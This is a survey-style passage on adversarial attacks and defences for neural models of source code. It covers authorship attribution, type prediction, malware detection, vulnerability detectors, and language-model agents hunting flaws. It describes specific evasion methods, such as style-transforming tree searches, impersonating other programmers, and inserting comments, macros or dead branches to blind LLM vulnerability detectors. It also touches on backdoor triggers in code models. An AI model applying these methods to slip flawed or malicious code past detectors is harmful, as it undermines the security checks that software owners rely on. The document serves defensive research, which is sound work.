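Bielik and Vechev note that some retained parts are small enough for a check of every valid edit, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on film reviews. For the parseInt call, the retained part contains no variable names, so running the network once checks its prediction for every renaming of the program's variables.

The number of runs needed for the check rises quickly as the retained part grows. If the retained part contains one variable name and the network's vocabulary has 10,000 names, the check takes 10,000 runs. With two variable names, it takes about 100 million. Inserted expressions are even harder to check, because an attacker can add any number of them unless the retained kinds of edge prevent them from attaching. A certificate for a later network in the chain would also have to cover the earlier networks, because the later network uses their answers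 as input.

A search found no published study that carries out this check. The paper suggests interval methods as an alternative for renaming, but describes scaling them to realistic networks as an open problem. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) gives certificates for models of code, but obtains them from a majority vote rather than by trying every edit.

### Type prediction since 2020

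*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) reports that language models trained on code now outperform the small specialised networks. These models have no graph edges to remove because they read the program as text, but they can still be misled. Lucchetti and Guha took programs on which two StarCoderBase models predicted a type correctly, then renamed variables and types or deleted other annotations until the prediction was wrong. In one case, renaming config to \_\_tmp0 changed the prediction from a dictionary to a type called Repository. Lucchetti and Guha discarded the programs on which these edits failed, so the study gives no attack success rate.

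Lucchetti and Guha also tested a repair. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on original and edited programs, then added that average to the activations when the model processed a new edited program. For the smaller model on Python, this corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types but only 24% of those caused by renaming variables. Adding random numbers instead corrected 17% of the variable-renaming errors.

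Ordinary renaming seems to matter less when the nearby code settles the type. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) chose 317 Python variables whose types were settled this way and gave each one a neutral name and a misleading one. Compared with the original names, the accuracy of three older language models changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But these results are averages over two new names per variable, so they are little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who can try a thousand names.

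Other results are less reassuring. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, trained simple classifiers to read types from the internal numbers of two code models, and found that the types were harder to recover when names contradicted them. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) reports that the smaller versions of GPT-5 match the full model on the paper's standard type-inference test, but do much worse on a version without helpful natural-language cues.

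Gorgone and Carcassi cite a later method, which Vechev co-authored in 2025, that uses types differently by enforcing a language's typing rules while a model writes code. The rules come from outside the model, so the method does not rely on the model having learned them.

Later work has kept the idea of discarding context more than the rest of the method, though mostly to improve accuracy. *TypePro* (2026) gives a language model slices of a program, chosen by following connections between functions, and outperforms several earlier models on TypeScript. Pashakhanloo's doctoral thesis removes unrelated context from large program graphs by walking along their edges, and reports gains in both robustness and performance. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) leaves the program intact and tries to remove only the misleading influence of its names. It tests this on tasks such as function naming, where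 renaming identifiers had cut conventional models' performance by an average of 55%.

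## Source code authorship and rewriting programs to a standard form

Bielik and Vechev discarded the parts of a program that a prediction did not need. A defender can instead keep the whole program and rewrite it to a standard form before classification, so that many versions become the same tree. Authorship attribution (working out who wrote a program) is a hard test of this defence because the rewriting removes some of the stylistic habits that the classifier relies on.

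### The 2019 attack on authorship attribution

Authorship attribution can help investigators catch plagiarism or trace malware, but it can also unmask programmers who want to stay anonymous. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, describe three kinds of evidence of authorship. Layout features include indentation, comments and brackets. Lexical features are counts of words and symbols, including variable names. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, such as how often one kind of node appears directly under another.

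A programmer's layout habits are easy to erase from code. In one study, a classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of the programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the code. This simple normaliser removed most of the layout evidence, along with the attacker's chance to forge it.

Quiring and colleagues therefore attacked the other two kinds of evidence. They collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 entrants in a programming competition. Each entrant had solved the same eight problems, so a program's subject could not reveal its author. They trained on seven problems and tested on the eighth. A random forest using lexical and syntactic features was right 90.4% of the time, and an LSTM using only lexical features was right 88.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

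The attack has 36 transformers, each designed to change a program's style but not its behaviour. They work mainly on the syntax tree. Some convert between for and while loops, some replace a data type with a wider one, and others rename variables to match another programmer's habits. A Monte-Carlo tree search chooses which transformers to apply. It tries sequences of up to five transformations, runs the classifier on the resulting programs and records the scores. It then keeps the opening transformation whose sequences had the best average score and searches again from there.

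The attack succeeded on 99% of the programs that the classifiers had identified correctly, which cut their accuracy to about 1%. Most successful attacks changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74. Given two samples of another programmer's code, the attack could also get a program attributed to that person in 77% of attempts against the random forest and 81% against the LSTM. Keeping the classifier secret would not prevent impersonation, because 52% of attempts still succeeded against the random forest when the attacker could query only a substitute model trained on other files.

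Every altered program gave the right output on the competition's test input, but this does not show that it is fully equivalent to the original. For example, one transformer replaces a string of any length with a fixed-size array, which would fail on a long enough input.

Here, unlike in Paaßen's experiments, an author's edits cannot change the true label, even if they rewrite every line, because the label depends only on who wrote the program. A guarantee limited to a few edits would therefore be of little use.

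### Why a standard form can give a guarantee

*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) sets out a defence against an attacker who can make any number of permitted edits, in any order. It describes this attacker, called a relational adversary, by a relation, which is a list of all pairs (x, z) such that one permitted edit turns x into z.

Suppose first that permitted edits can always be undone by other permitted edits. Inputs then fall into groups, and an attacker can get from any member of a group to any other but never leave the group. The normaliser N picks one member of each group as its standard form. The argument has four steps:

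1. The attacker turns x into z by some sequence of permitted edits.
2. Because the edits can be undone, x and z belong to the same group.
3. The normaliser returns the same standard form for both, so N(x) = N(z).
4. The classifier f receives only the standard form, so f(N(x)) = f(N(z)) and its answer cannot change.

The proof holds for any classifier f, however well or badly it was trained. It requires that N return exactly the same tree for every member of a group, and that the relation include every edit the attacker makes. The defender also has to train f on normalised programs, since f will receive only those as input.

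Merging a group of programs into one standard form can reduce accuracy on unedited inputs, because the programs may have different labels. Wang and colleagues prove that, for reversible edits, merging does not reduce the best achievable accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier is right on a program x and on everything the attacker can turn x into, which includes its standard form N(x). A second classifier that always returns the first one's answer for the standard form is then right on every version of x. This result applies to the best possible classifier, not to one trained on seven programs per author.

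Normalising edits that cannot be undone may reduce accuracy. A longer version of the work, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), gives an example in which an attacker can turn x into either z₁ or z₂ but cannot go back. Suppose the three have different labels, x makes up 2% of inputs, and z₁ and z₂ make up 49% each. Merging all three into one standard form limits accuracy to 49%, while a classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly and misclassifies x reaches 98%. Adding code can create this pattern, because an attacker can extend a short stub into either of two programs with different purposes. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest normalising the reversible edits and using adversarial training for the rest.

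### Two loops that become one tree

Here are two ways to print a list of whole numbers backwards in C++:

```
for (i = k; i > 0; i--)
  cout << ans[i];
```

```
i = k;
while (i > 0) {
  printf("%d", ans[i]);
  i--;
}
```

With some details omitted, their trees are Block(For(Assign(i, k), Greater(i, 0), Decrement(i), Cout(Item(ans, i)))) and Block(Assign(i, k), While(Greater(i, 0), Body(Printf(Item(ans, i)), Decrement(i)))).

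Wang and colleagues built a rewriter that scores each program by adding up 16 features, including the numbers of for loops and of C-style input and output calls. It applies any rule that lowers the score and stops when no rule does.

1. The first program scores 1 for its for loop. The rewriter moves the assignment in front of the loop, changes For to While and puts the decrement at the end of the body. The score is now 0.
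2. The second program scores 1 for printf. The rewriter replaces it with cout, which also brings the score to 0.

Both trees are now Block(Assign(i, k), While(Greater(i, 0), Body(Cout(Item(ans, i)), Decrement(i)))).

Each rule lowers the score by at least 1, so the number of steps can't exceed the starting score. This shows that the rewriting stops, but not that all versions of a program end at the same tree. The rules must also preserve the program's behavior. If the for loop contained a continue statement, moving the decrement to the end of the body would let the program skip the decrement and perhaps run forever.

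The rewriter misses this third version:

```
j = 0;
while (j < k) {
  cout << ans[k - j];
  j++;
}
```

The edited loop prints the same numbers in the same order, and the program behaves as before if no later code uses i. But the edited loop contains no for loop and no printf, so the rewriter doesn't convert it to the same tree as the original. A defender could add a rule for loops that count the other way, but the attacker could then replace the loop with a recursive function.

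No normaliser can always finish and give two programs the same tree exactly when they behave alike. Suppose one could. For any program p, let q be a program that runs p silently and then prints "done", and let r be a program that prints "done" immediately. Then q and r behave alike exactly when p eventually stops, so comparing their standard forms would reveal whether p stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. A normaliser can still be complete for a fixed list of edits. It can also cover every edit by merging programs that behave differently, but in the extreme case it maps all programs to one tree, and the classifier can't tell any of them apart.

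### Normalisation against adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tested their rewriter on the programs from the 2019 attack. They count each option of a transformer as a separate transformation, which gives 42 for that attack, and their rewriter covers 35 of them. They trained both original classifiers on normalised programs and compared them with an adversarially trained LSTM.

The table shows the percentage of programs attributed to the right author. The non-adaptive attack searches as if there were no normaliser, while the adaptive attack runs the normaliser at every step. Both use the 35 covered transformations, and the last row adds the other seven.

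| Attack | Normalised forest | Normalised LSTM | Adversarially trained LSTM | Undefended forest | Undefended LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| Non-adaptive | 72.3 | 73.7 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive | 70.5 | 71.2 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive, all 42 | 37.3 | 49.9 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Under the adaptive attack, the normalised LSTM classified 71.2% of programs correctly, compared with 30.8% for the adversarially trained one. If the rewriter were exact, the normalised LSTM would have stayed at 78.7%, because none of the 35 transformations could have changed its input. The drop of 7.5 points means the rewriter sometimes turns two versions of the same program into different trees. The proof therefore does not apply to the system Wang and colleagues tested, and a better search might lower its accuracy further.

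The seven uncovered transformations did much more damage, cutting the LSTM's accuracy by another 21 points and the forest's by 33. The forest's result varied widely across the eight problems, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

Adversarial training did badly partly because the full attack was too slow to use in training. Wang and colleagues cut the maximum length of the search from 25 steps to 5 and the number of random trials at each step from 50 to 10, and generated new examples only once per pass through the data. Training still took more than 20 days on a 72-core machine, while normalising all the programs took less than 12 hours. The trained network classified about 60% of programs correctly under the weakened attack but only 25–31% under the full one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well adversarial training could do with more computing time.

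### The evidence that normalisation removes

On programs that had not been attacked, normalisation lowered the random forest's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and the LSTM's by 9.7. A preference for `for` loops helps identify an honest author, but the rewriter removes it even when there is no attack.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many programs attackers have altered. By the figures for the attack with all 42 transformations, the normalised LSTM is more accurate overall only if they have altered at least 17% of the programs, and the normalised forest only if they have altered at least 28%. An investigator tracing malware authors might expect that many altered programs, but a teacher checking homework for plagiarism might not.

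Wang and colleagues did not normalise the names of variables and functions, because they thought doing so could obscure who the author really was. But keeping the names leaves the classifier open to impersonation, since names are also what an impersonator most wants to change. In the 2019 attack, the transformers that copy a target's names, constants and type definitions accounted for 38% of the edits used to impersonate someone against the random forest and 48% against the LSTM.

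A normaliser that gave all programs with the same behaviour the same tree would be worse still for this task, even if one could exist. All 204 programmers solved the same eight problems, so if their solutions to a problem behaved alike on every input, they would all become one tree, and the classifier could do no better than chance at identifying their authors.

### Normalising malware features

Malware detection is better suited to normalisation, because the label depends on what a program does. Wang and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs. Their detector's input was 22,761 zeros and ones recording which system functions each program calls, so, like the PDF detectors, it was tested on features rather than trees.

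The attacker could add function calls or swap one function for an equivalent. Swaps alone give a program with 20 calls, each with three interchangeable versions, about 3.5 billion variants. The normaliser replaces each of nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions with a single feature, which is 1 if the program uses any function in the group. Swaps within a group then don't change the classifier's input. Added calls still can, so Wang and colleagues used adversarial training to defend against them.

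| Detector | Malware missed, no attack (%) | Malware missed under attack (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 5.0 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial training alone | 5.8 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Undefended | 6.2 | 100 | 10.0 |

Most of the evasions that got past adversarial training alone came from an attack that searches each group for the most harmful combination of functions. This attack took too much computation to run during training, but the normaliser removes those combinations without a search. There were only about two extra false alarms per hundred harmless programs, but all three detectors would be impractical for scanning ordinary computers, where nearly all files are harmless. The attacks also altered lists of features and did not have to produce working malware.

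### Training on restyled code

Adversarial training is still the main defence for models of code, according to a survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). For authorship, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, made it cheaper by restyling the training programs without a search. They listed 23 attributes of style, such as how a programmer names variables, where they declare them and which loops they prefer. RoPGen then works in three steps:

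1. It rewrites each training program to imitate every other author and keeps the true author as the label.
2. It makes further copies with smaller changes of style.
3. It trains the full network on the originals and imitations, and trains smaller parts of the same network on the copies with smaller changes. The losses are added together.

Li and colleagues applied RoPGen to a version of the LSTM method above, which reads words, and to a classifier that reads paths through the syntax tree. They tested both against the 2019 tree search, limited to three transformations, and against a new "hiding" attack that restyles a program to look like another author's without querying the classifier. The table gives results on the 204 competition entrants. Attack success is the percentage of correctly classified programs that the classifier attributed to someone else after the attack.

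| Classifier | Training | Accuracy | Tree search succeeds | Hiding succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Ordinary | 88.2 | 87.7 | 94.8 |
| Words | RoPGen | 92.1 | 58.3 | 15.0 |
| Tree paths | Ordinary | 84.8 | 81.3 | 95.0 |
| Tree paths | RoPGen | 67.6 | 60.0 | 35.0 |

Across four data sets in C, C++ and Java, RoPGen cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 41.0 percentage points when the goal was attribution to any wrong author, and by 22.8 points when the gowas to impersonate a specific author. The word-based classifier also became more accurate on untouched programs, probably because the restyled copies gave it more varied training examples. The tree-based classifier lost 17 points on this data set.

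The defence worked much better against hiding than against the tree search. Hiding is the easier test because it uses the same restyling method as the training data and does not react to the classifier. When the tree search could make five transformations instead of three, its success rate against the word-based classifier rose from 58.3% to 66.6%. This implies that the classifier was about 31% accurate under attack, compared with 49.9% for the normalised LSTM under a search that could make many more transformations. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues attacked programs by only 20 of the authors.

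Most of the benefit came from the restyled programs. Leaving out the third step's training of smaller networks raised the tree-search attack's success rate only from 58.3% to 62.7%, and the hiding attack's from 15.0% to 15.4%. RoPGen gives no guarantee of robustness.

### Language models as normalisers

A language model could undo edits that nobody has written a rule for. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested this on malware disguised to hide how it works. Rule-based tools often failed on variations they had not been built for, while a language model trained for the task did best at preserving what the code computes.

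The guarantee, however, holds only if every version of a program is rewritten to the same form, and a language model does not ensure this. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested ten models on rewriting programs that contained backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to react to. The best model, which had 14 billion parameters, disrupted 48.17% of the triggers made from semantics-preserving edits, more than models several times its size. Simpler triggers, made by inserting code, were much easier to remove.

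Other systems have the model describe a program instead of rewriting it. IntelGuard, from *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), turns Python packages into descriptions of their behaviour before deciding whether they are malicious. After a standard tool replaced names in the packages with random strings, IntelGuard's accuracy was 96.5%, 2.5 points lower than on the originals. Conventional machine-learning detectors lost between 7 and 23 points. The tool did not adapt to IntelGuard, so this test resembles the non-adaptive row in the authorship results.

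Deobfuscation also helped *MalCVE* (2025), which decompiles programs before a language model examines them. Without that step, the model was worse at identifying the specific libraries and methods a program used. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, found that GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old, often misclassified malware after a compiler had obfuscated it.

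Simple rules can be effective where they apply. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) stripped comments and preprocessor directives from C and C++ code, which reduced the success of attacks hidden in them to zero. Stripping comments does not stop attacks hidden in variable names. It also changed the answers on code that had not been attacked. With the comments gone, one model correctly flagged 1,685 vulnerable programs instead of 1,552, so its answers had depended on text that never runs.

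Literature searches found no test of a language-model normaliser against an attacker who runs it at every step of the search for adversarial edits, as Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack did with their rewriter. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025), which uses a language model to judge and clean code before classification, would be a good defence to test this way. The attacker could look for edits that the model leaves in place or that make it rewrite the program incorrectly.

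Language models that identify authors directly remain sensitive to style. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to restyle programs and kept only the 35,498 that passed checks on their behaviour and on the changes made. Swapping `for` and `while` loops was among the most effective ways to mislead the models, and a single rewriting rule can undo it. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), accuracy under the 2019 tree-search attack was as high as 70% when the prompt included a warning that someone might have altered the code.

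## Vulnerability detection and retraining on edited programs

RoPGen's retrained authorship classifiers did best against an attack that used the same restyling method as their training data. This result doesn't show whether retraining teaches a classifier to ignore style in general or only the edits it has seen. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, trained vulnerability detectors on one edit, tested them on another, and found that the training did not help on average.

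### Detectors and their data

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a piece of source code, usually a single C or C++ function, contains a security flaw. Some companies run detectors automatically before accepting new code, so anyone who wants a flawed function accepted has a reason to edit it until the detector misses the flaw.

The most widely used data set, Devign, has about 26,400 C functions from two open-source projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Its creators labelled 45.6% of them vulnerable, so a detector that classified every function as not vulnerable would be right about 54% of the time. Many labels are wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes.

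Another common data set, VulDeePecker, has 61,600 samples, of which 17,700 are vulnerable. Detectors score much higher on it, partly because it contains giveaways. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that certain buffer sizes appear in only one of the two classes, and that a simple linear classifier beat the neural network published with the data. Risse and Böhme found more giveaways, such as the comment "bad" above vulnerable functions, and replaced them before training.

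### Three edits and a patch

This function adds up the n numbers in a list:

```
int sum(int *a, int n) {
  int s = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    s += a[i];
  return s;
}
```

It has a flaw. The loop should stop before i reaches n, but it runs once more and reads past the end of the list. Three kinds of semantics-preserving edit leave the flaw in place:

- Renaming s to total relabels three leaves of the syntax tree and does not change its shape.
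- Adding dead code, such as a branch that never runs, inserts nodes.
- Restructuring the control flow, for example by turning the for loop into a while loop, deletes some nodes and inserts others.

Changing `<=` to `<` removes the flaw. If operators are node labels, this patch relabels one node, so it is a smaller edit than any of the other three. A good detector has to change its prediction for this patch but not for the larger edits.

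### Earlier tests on method names

Two studies from 2020 measured how often such edits change the predictions of ordinary models, without retraining them. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) applied seven edits to Java methods and tested code2vec and code2seq, which read paths through the syntax tree and predict a method's name from its body. Renaming the variable `other` to `var0` in one method changed code2vec's prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`.

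In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) added a graph network and kept six of the edits. They left out the insertion of try-catch blocks, which changes how a program handles errors. Across 2.8 million edited methods, renaming one variable changed 45% of code2vec's predictions, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of the graph network's. Adding an unused statement changed between 34% and 39% of predictions.

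These figures understate how stable the models were on correct predictions, because most of the original predictions were wrong and many of the changes replaced one wrong name with another. The edits changed between 10% and 43% of code2vec's correct predictions, depending on the edit and data set, but only between 2% and 9% of the graph network's.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

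Risse and Böhme studied six transformers that read programs as text, including five from the Devign leaderboard. Ten of their 11 edits were renaming the parameters, reordering them, renaming the function, inserting code that never runs, inserting a comment, removing all comments, adding white space, moving the body into a separate function, adding a call to a new function, and pasting in code from the training set as a comment. The eleventh applied one of these ten at random to each function. None of the edits rewrote a loop or a condition.

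For each model, they compared the ordinary result with three others:

1. Train on the original functions and test on functions with edit A.
2. Train on functions with edit A and test on functions with edit A.
3. Train on functions with edit B and test on functions with edit A.

If retraining taught a model to ignore irrelevant changes in general, the third result would be better than the first. The table gives the ordinary accuracy on Devign and the average drop in percentage points in each case.

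| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Trained on originals | Trained on the same edit | Trained on a different edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Average | 65.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

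Training on the same edit recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training on a different edit left all six models slightly less accurate than training on the original functions.

On VulDeePecker, Risse and Böhme used the F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. Edits lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.3 points without retraining, 0.8 points after training on the same edit and 5.9 points after training on a different one. The pattern was less uniform here, as the scores of GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa fell slightly less after training on a different edit than with no retraining.

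A likely explanation is that training on one kind of edit teaches a model to ignore only that kind. If every training function, flawed or not, contains an inserted comment, the comment does not help predict the label, so the model learns to disregard it. This training does not discourage the model from relying on the order of the parameters.

The evidence that retraining fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The extra loss on Devign is 0.7 points, or about 19 more errors in a test set of 2,700 functions, and the experiment's design may have caused some of that loss. Risse and Böhme replaced every training function with its edited version, so a model trained on edit B was tested on functions that had edit A and lacked edit B. Someone retraining a detector for real use would normally keep the originals and add the edited copies.

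The averages also don't show how much the effect varied between edits. Renaming, adding white space and removing comments each lowered performance by about one point or less. Adding a call to a new function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model, and pasting in training code as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

### Mixed edits and patched functions

Risse and Böhme also trained models on a mixture of edits. They left out one edit, applied a random choice of the other nine to each training function, and tested on the edit they had left out. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than training on a single different edit but less than training on the test edit itself.

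Variety therefore seems to help, but the test does not show how far the benefit extends, because several of the edits are similar. For example, a model tested on pasted comments had already trained on functions with other comments inserted. To rule out this overlap, Risse and Böhme would have had to leave every edit that adds a comment out of training.

They then tested whether the detectors could recognise a patch. They paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign with the repaired versions from the same projects. A detector that gave the same answer for both versions of every function would be right 50% of the time. The six models, trained on the usual data, averaged 43%, and they got both versions wrong more often than they got both right. Training on such pairs raised the average to 60%, but these models scored only 56% on the ordinary test set.

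This result limits what we can conclude from any robustness figure for these detectors. A detector that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore patches. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with images of digits.

### Why the search for the worst edit is hard

Risse and Böhme's training edits were fixed in advance, without regard to the model's weaknesses. Adversarial training instead has to find the worst edit for each program. If a function has ten variables and 10,000 possible names for each, there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to rename them, before counting dead code or restructured loops. Gradients are of limited help in this search, because a small change to the numbers that represent a name rarely produces another real name. The search also has to be repeated for every training function as the network's weights change.

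*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, which trained on edited programs in 2020, kept the search manageable by allowing one transformation per program. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoided searching over real edits altogether. Their method, SPACE, alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent pieces of words. It solves

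min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(φ(X) + δ), y),

where φ(X) is the list of embeddings for program X, δ is the shift added to them, ε is the largest shift allowed, and the other symbols are the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The shift can be any size up to ε, so the network's gradients can guide the search directly.

SPACE shifts only identifiers, such as the names of variables and functions, because even a small change to a keyword might alter what the program means. It also gives every occurrence of an identifier the same shift, just as a real renaming would. Training on a program takes four steps:

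1. Set every shift to zero and run the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the weights and for each identifier's shift.
3. Move each shift a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a shift is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Run the network again with the new shifts. After a set number of runs, average the gradients for the weights and update the weights.

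Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the gradient for one identifier is (3, 4), the step size is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. The gradient has length 5, so the first step moves the shift to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. If the gradient keeps the same direction, the second step moves the shift to (0.12, 0.16). This shift has length 0.2, which exceeds ε, so SPACE shortens it to (0.09, 0.12).

The shifted numbers usually do not correspond to any real name, so the network trains on programs that nobody could write. The allowed shifts are also not guaranteed to include the renamings an attacker would choose, and none of them represents an added branch or a rewritten loop.

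Li and colleagues tested SPACE on data they call Defects4J, although their description and cited source match Devign. The table shows GraphCodeBERT's accuracy and the success rates of three attacks that search for harmful names. "Edited copies" means ordinary training on programs with semantics-preserving edits.

| Training | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT, greedy search | ALERT, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
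| Ordinary | 64.1 | 55.2 | 71.9 | 77.0 |
| Edited copies | 63.5 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 75.9 |
| Shifts to every word | 64.5 | 52.4 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| SPACE | 66.1 | 44.3 | 61.0 | 65.9 |

Retraining on edited copies barely changed the attack success rates. SPACE cut them by about 11 points and made the detector two points more accurate on unedited programs. The strongest attack still succeeded on two thirds of the functions that the detector had classified correctly. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 23%, compared with 15% for ordinary training.

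Risse and Böhme's figures for renaming should not reassure a defender, because the new names were random. Those names lowered their models' accuracy by about one point, while an attack that searched for harmful names changed 77% of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers on what appears to be the same data.

Some evidence suggests that SPACE helps against edits it did not train on. Li and colleagues combined three transformations in a test of code search, where the model must find the program that matches a description. GraphCodeBERT's score fell by 6.6 points with ordinary training and by 2.1 with SPACE. But renaming was one of the three, and they did not report results for the other two without it.

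### Language models under edits

A larger model trained on far more code might need less special training, but *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that renaming, reordering and even reformatting code still made detectors worse.

Results vary widely between tests. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), UniXcoder's performance fell by an average of only 0.1% after edits such as converting loops and reversing comparisons. But in Risse and Böhme's study, UniXcoder lost more accuracy than any other model, and inserted comments affected it especially badly. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which gives a language model only selected slices of a program, was steadier on some data sets than on others.

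*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reports the broadest attack on language models used as detectors. The researchers used 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and five edits: renaming an identifier, adding a comment, adding an unused macro, adding a disabled block and adding a branch that never runs. They chose the inserted text by attacking one model, then used the same text against six others. The table shows the percentage of flaws that each model found in the original functions, and the percentage it found no matter which of the five edits the attacker used.

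| Model | Original functions | Under every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| CodeAstra 7B | 69.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 6.0 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 41.2 |

GPT-5-mini kept 56% of its correct detections, while GPT-4o, which is about a year older, kept 13%. However, GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of harmless functions, and a detector that readily labels code vulnerable is harder to evade. GPT-5-mini's figure of 41.2% is also an upper limit, because the researchers could not compute gradients for it. Using gradients against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B raised the success rate of renaming from 27% to 93%.

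The same researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five edits and then attacked it again with newly chosen text. The success rate of comments fell from 42% to 0.2%, and that of disabled blocks fell from 99% to 0%. Dead branches still succeeded 68% of the time, down from 87%. The success rate of renaming rose from 43% to 90% even though the training had included renaming, so training on an edit does not guarantee protection against new instances of it. The share of detections that survived all five attacks rose only from 0.1% to 3.9%, and the share of flaws the model found in unedited functions fell from 31.0% to 24.7%.

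### Agents that search whole projects

The strongest current models work as agents, which can read an entire project. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a flaw in a project and write an input that triggers it. An agent cannot succeed at this by flagging everything. The researchers wanted to protect software from hostile agents, so the defender edits the code in their study, but the results apply equally to an agent that checks code for its owner.

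They collected 21 kinds of edit from the histories of real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing nested branches with early exits. They confirmed that each edited project passed its tests, behaved the same on inputs from 48 hours of automated testing, and still contained the flaw. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before the edits and the average percentage after them.

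| Model | Original | Edited | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 37 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53 | 32 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 48 | 22 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 18 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 12 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 10 | 6 | 38 |

The results also depended on the software running the model. The figures for GPT-6 Sol come from OpenAI's Codex, and its result fell from 30% there to 17% in Claude Code.

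Six standard edits, including renaming and dead code, lowered the average success rate across all the agents from 33% to 27%, while the edits from real projects lowered it to 19%. The standard edits were also easier to undo. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol which edit they had applied and let it rewrite the project before looking for the flaw. This raised its success rate by 26 points on the standard edits but by only 3.5 points on the others. A language model can therefore act as a normaliser for simple edits, but this one could not undo ordinary refactoring.

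The sample is small, about ten projects judging by the published figures. Zhu and colleagues chose these projects because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved them in their original form, so any change could easily make them harder. Success rates also fell when the researchers reversed four of the edits. A further test on eight randomly chosen projects reduces this concern, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate still fell from 67% to 37%. The agents were not allowed to compile or run the code. Running it would let them test their guesses, which might make their performance much steadier.

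Random edits do less damage to agents on an easier kind of task. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, had agents repair problems described in a written report. Semantics-preserving edits lowered the repair success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. A model that was among the steadiest with one agent program was the least steady with another.

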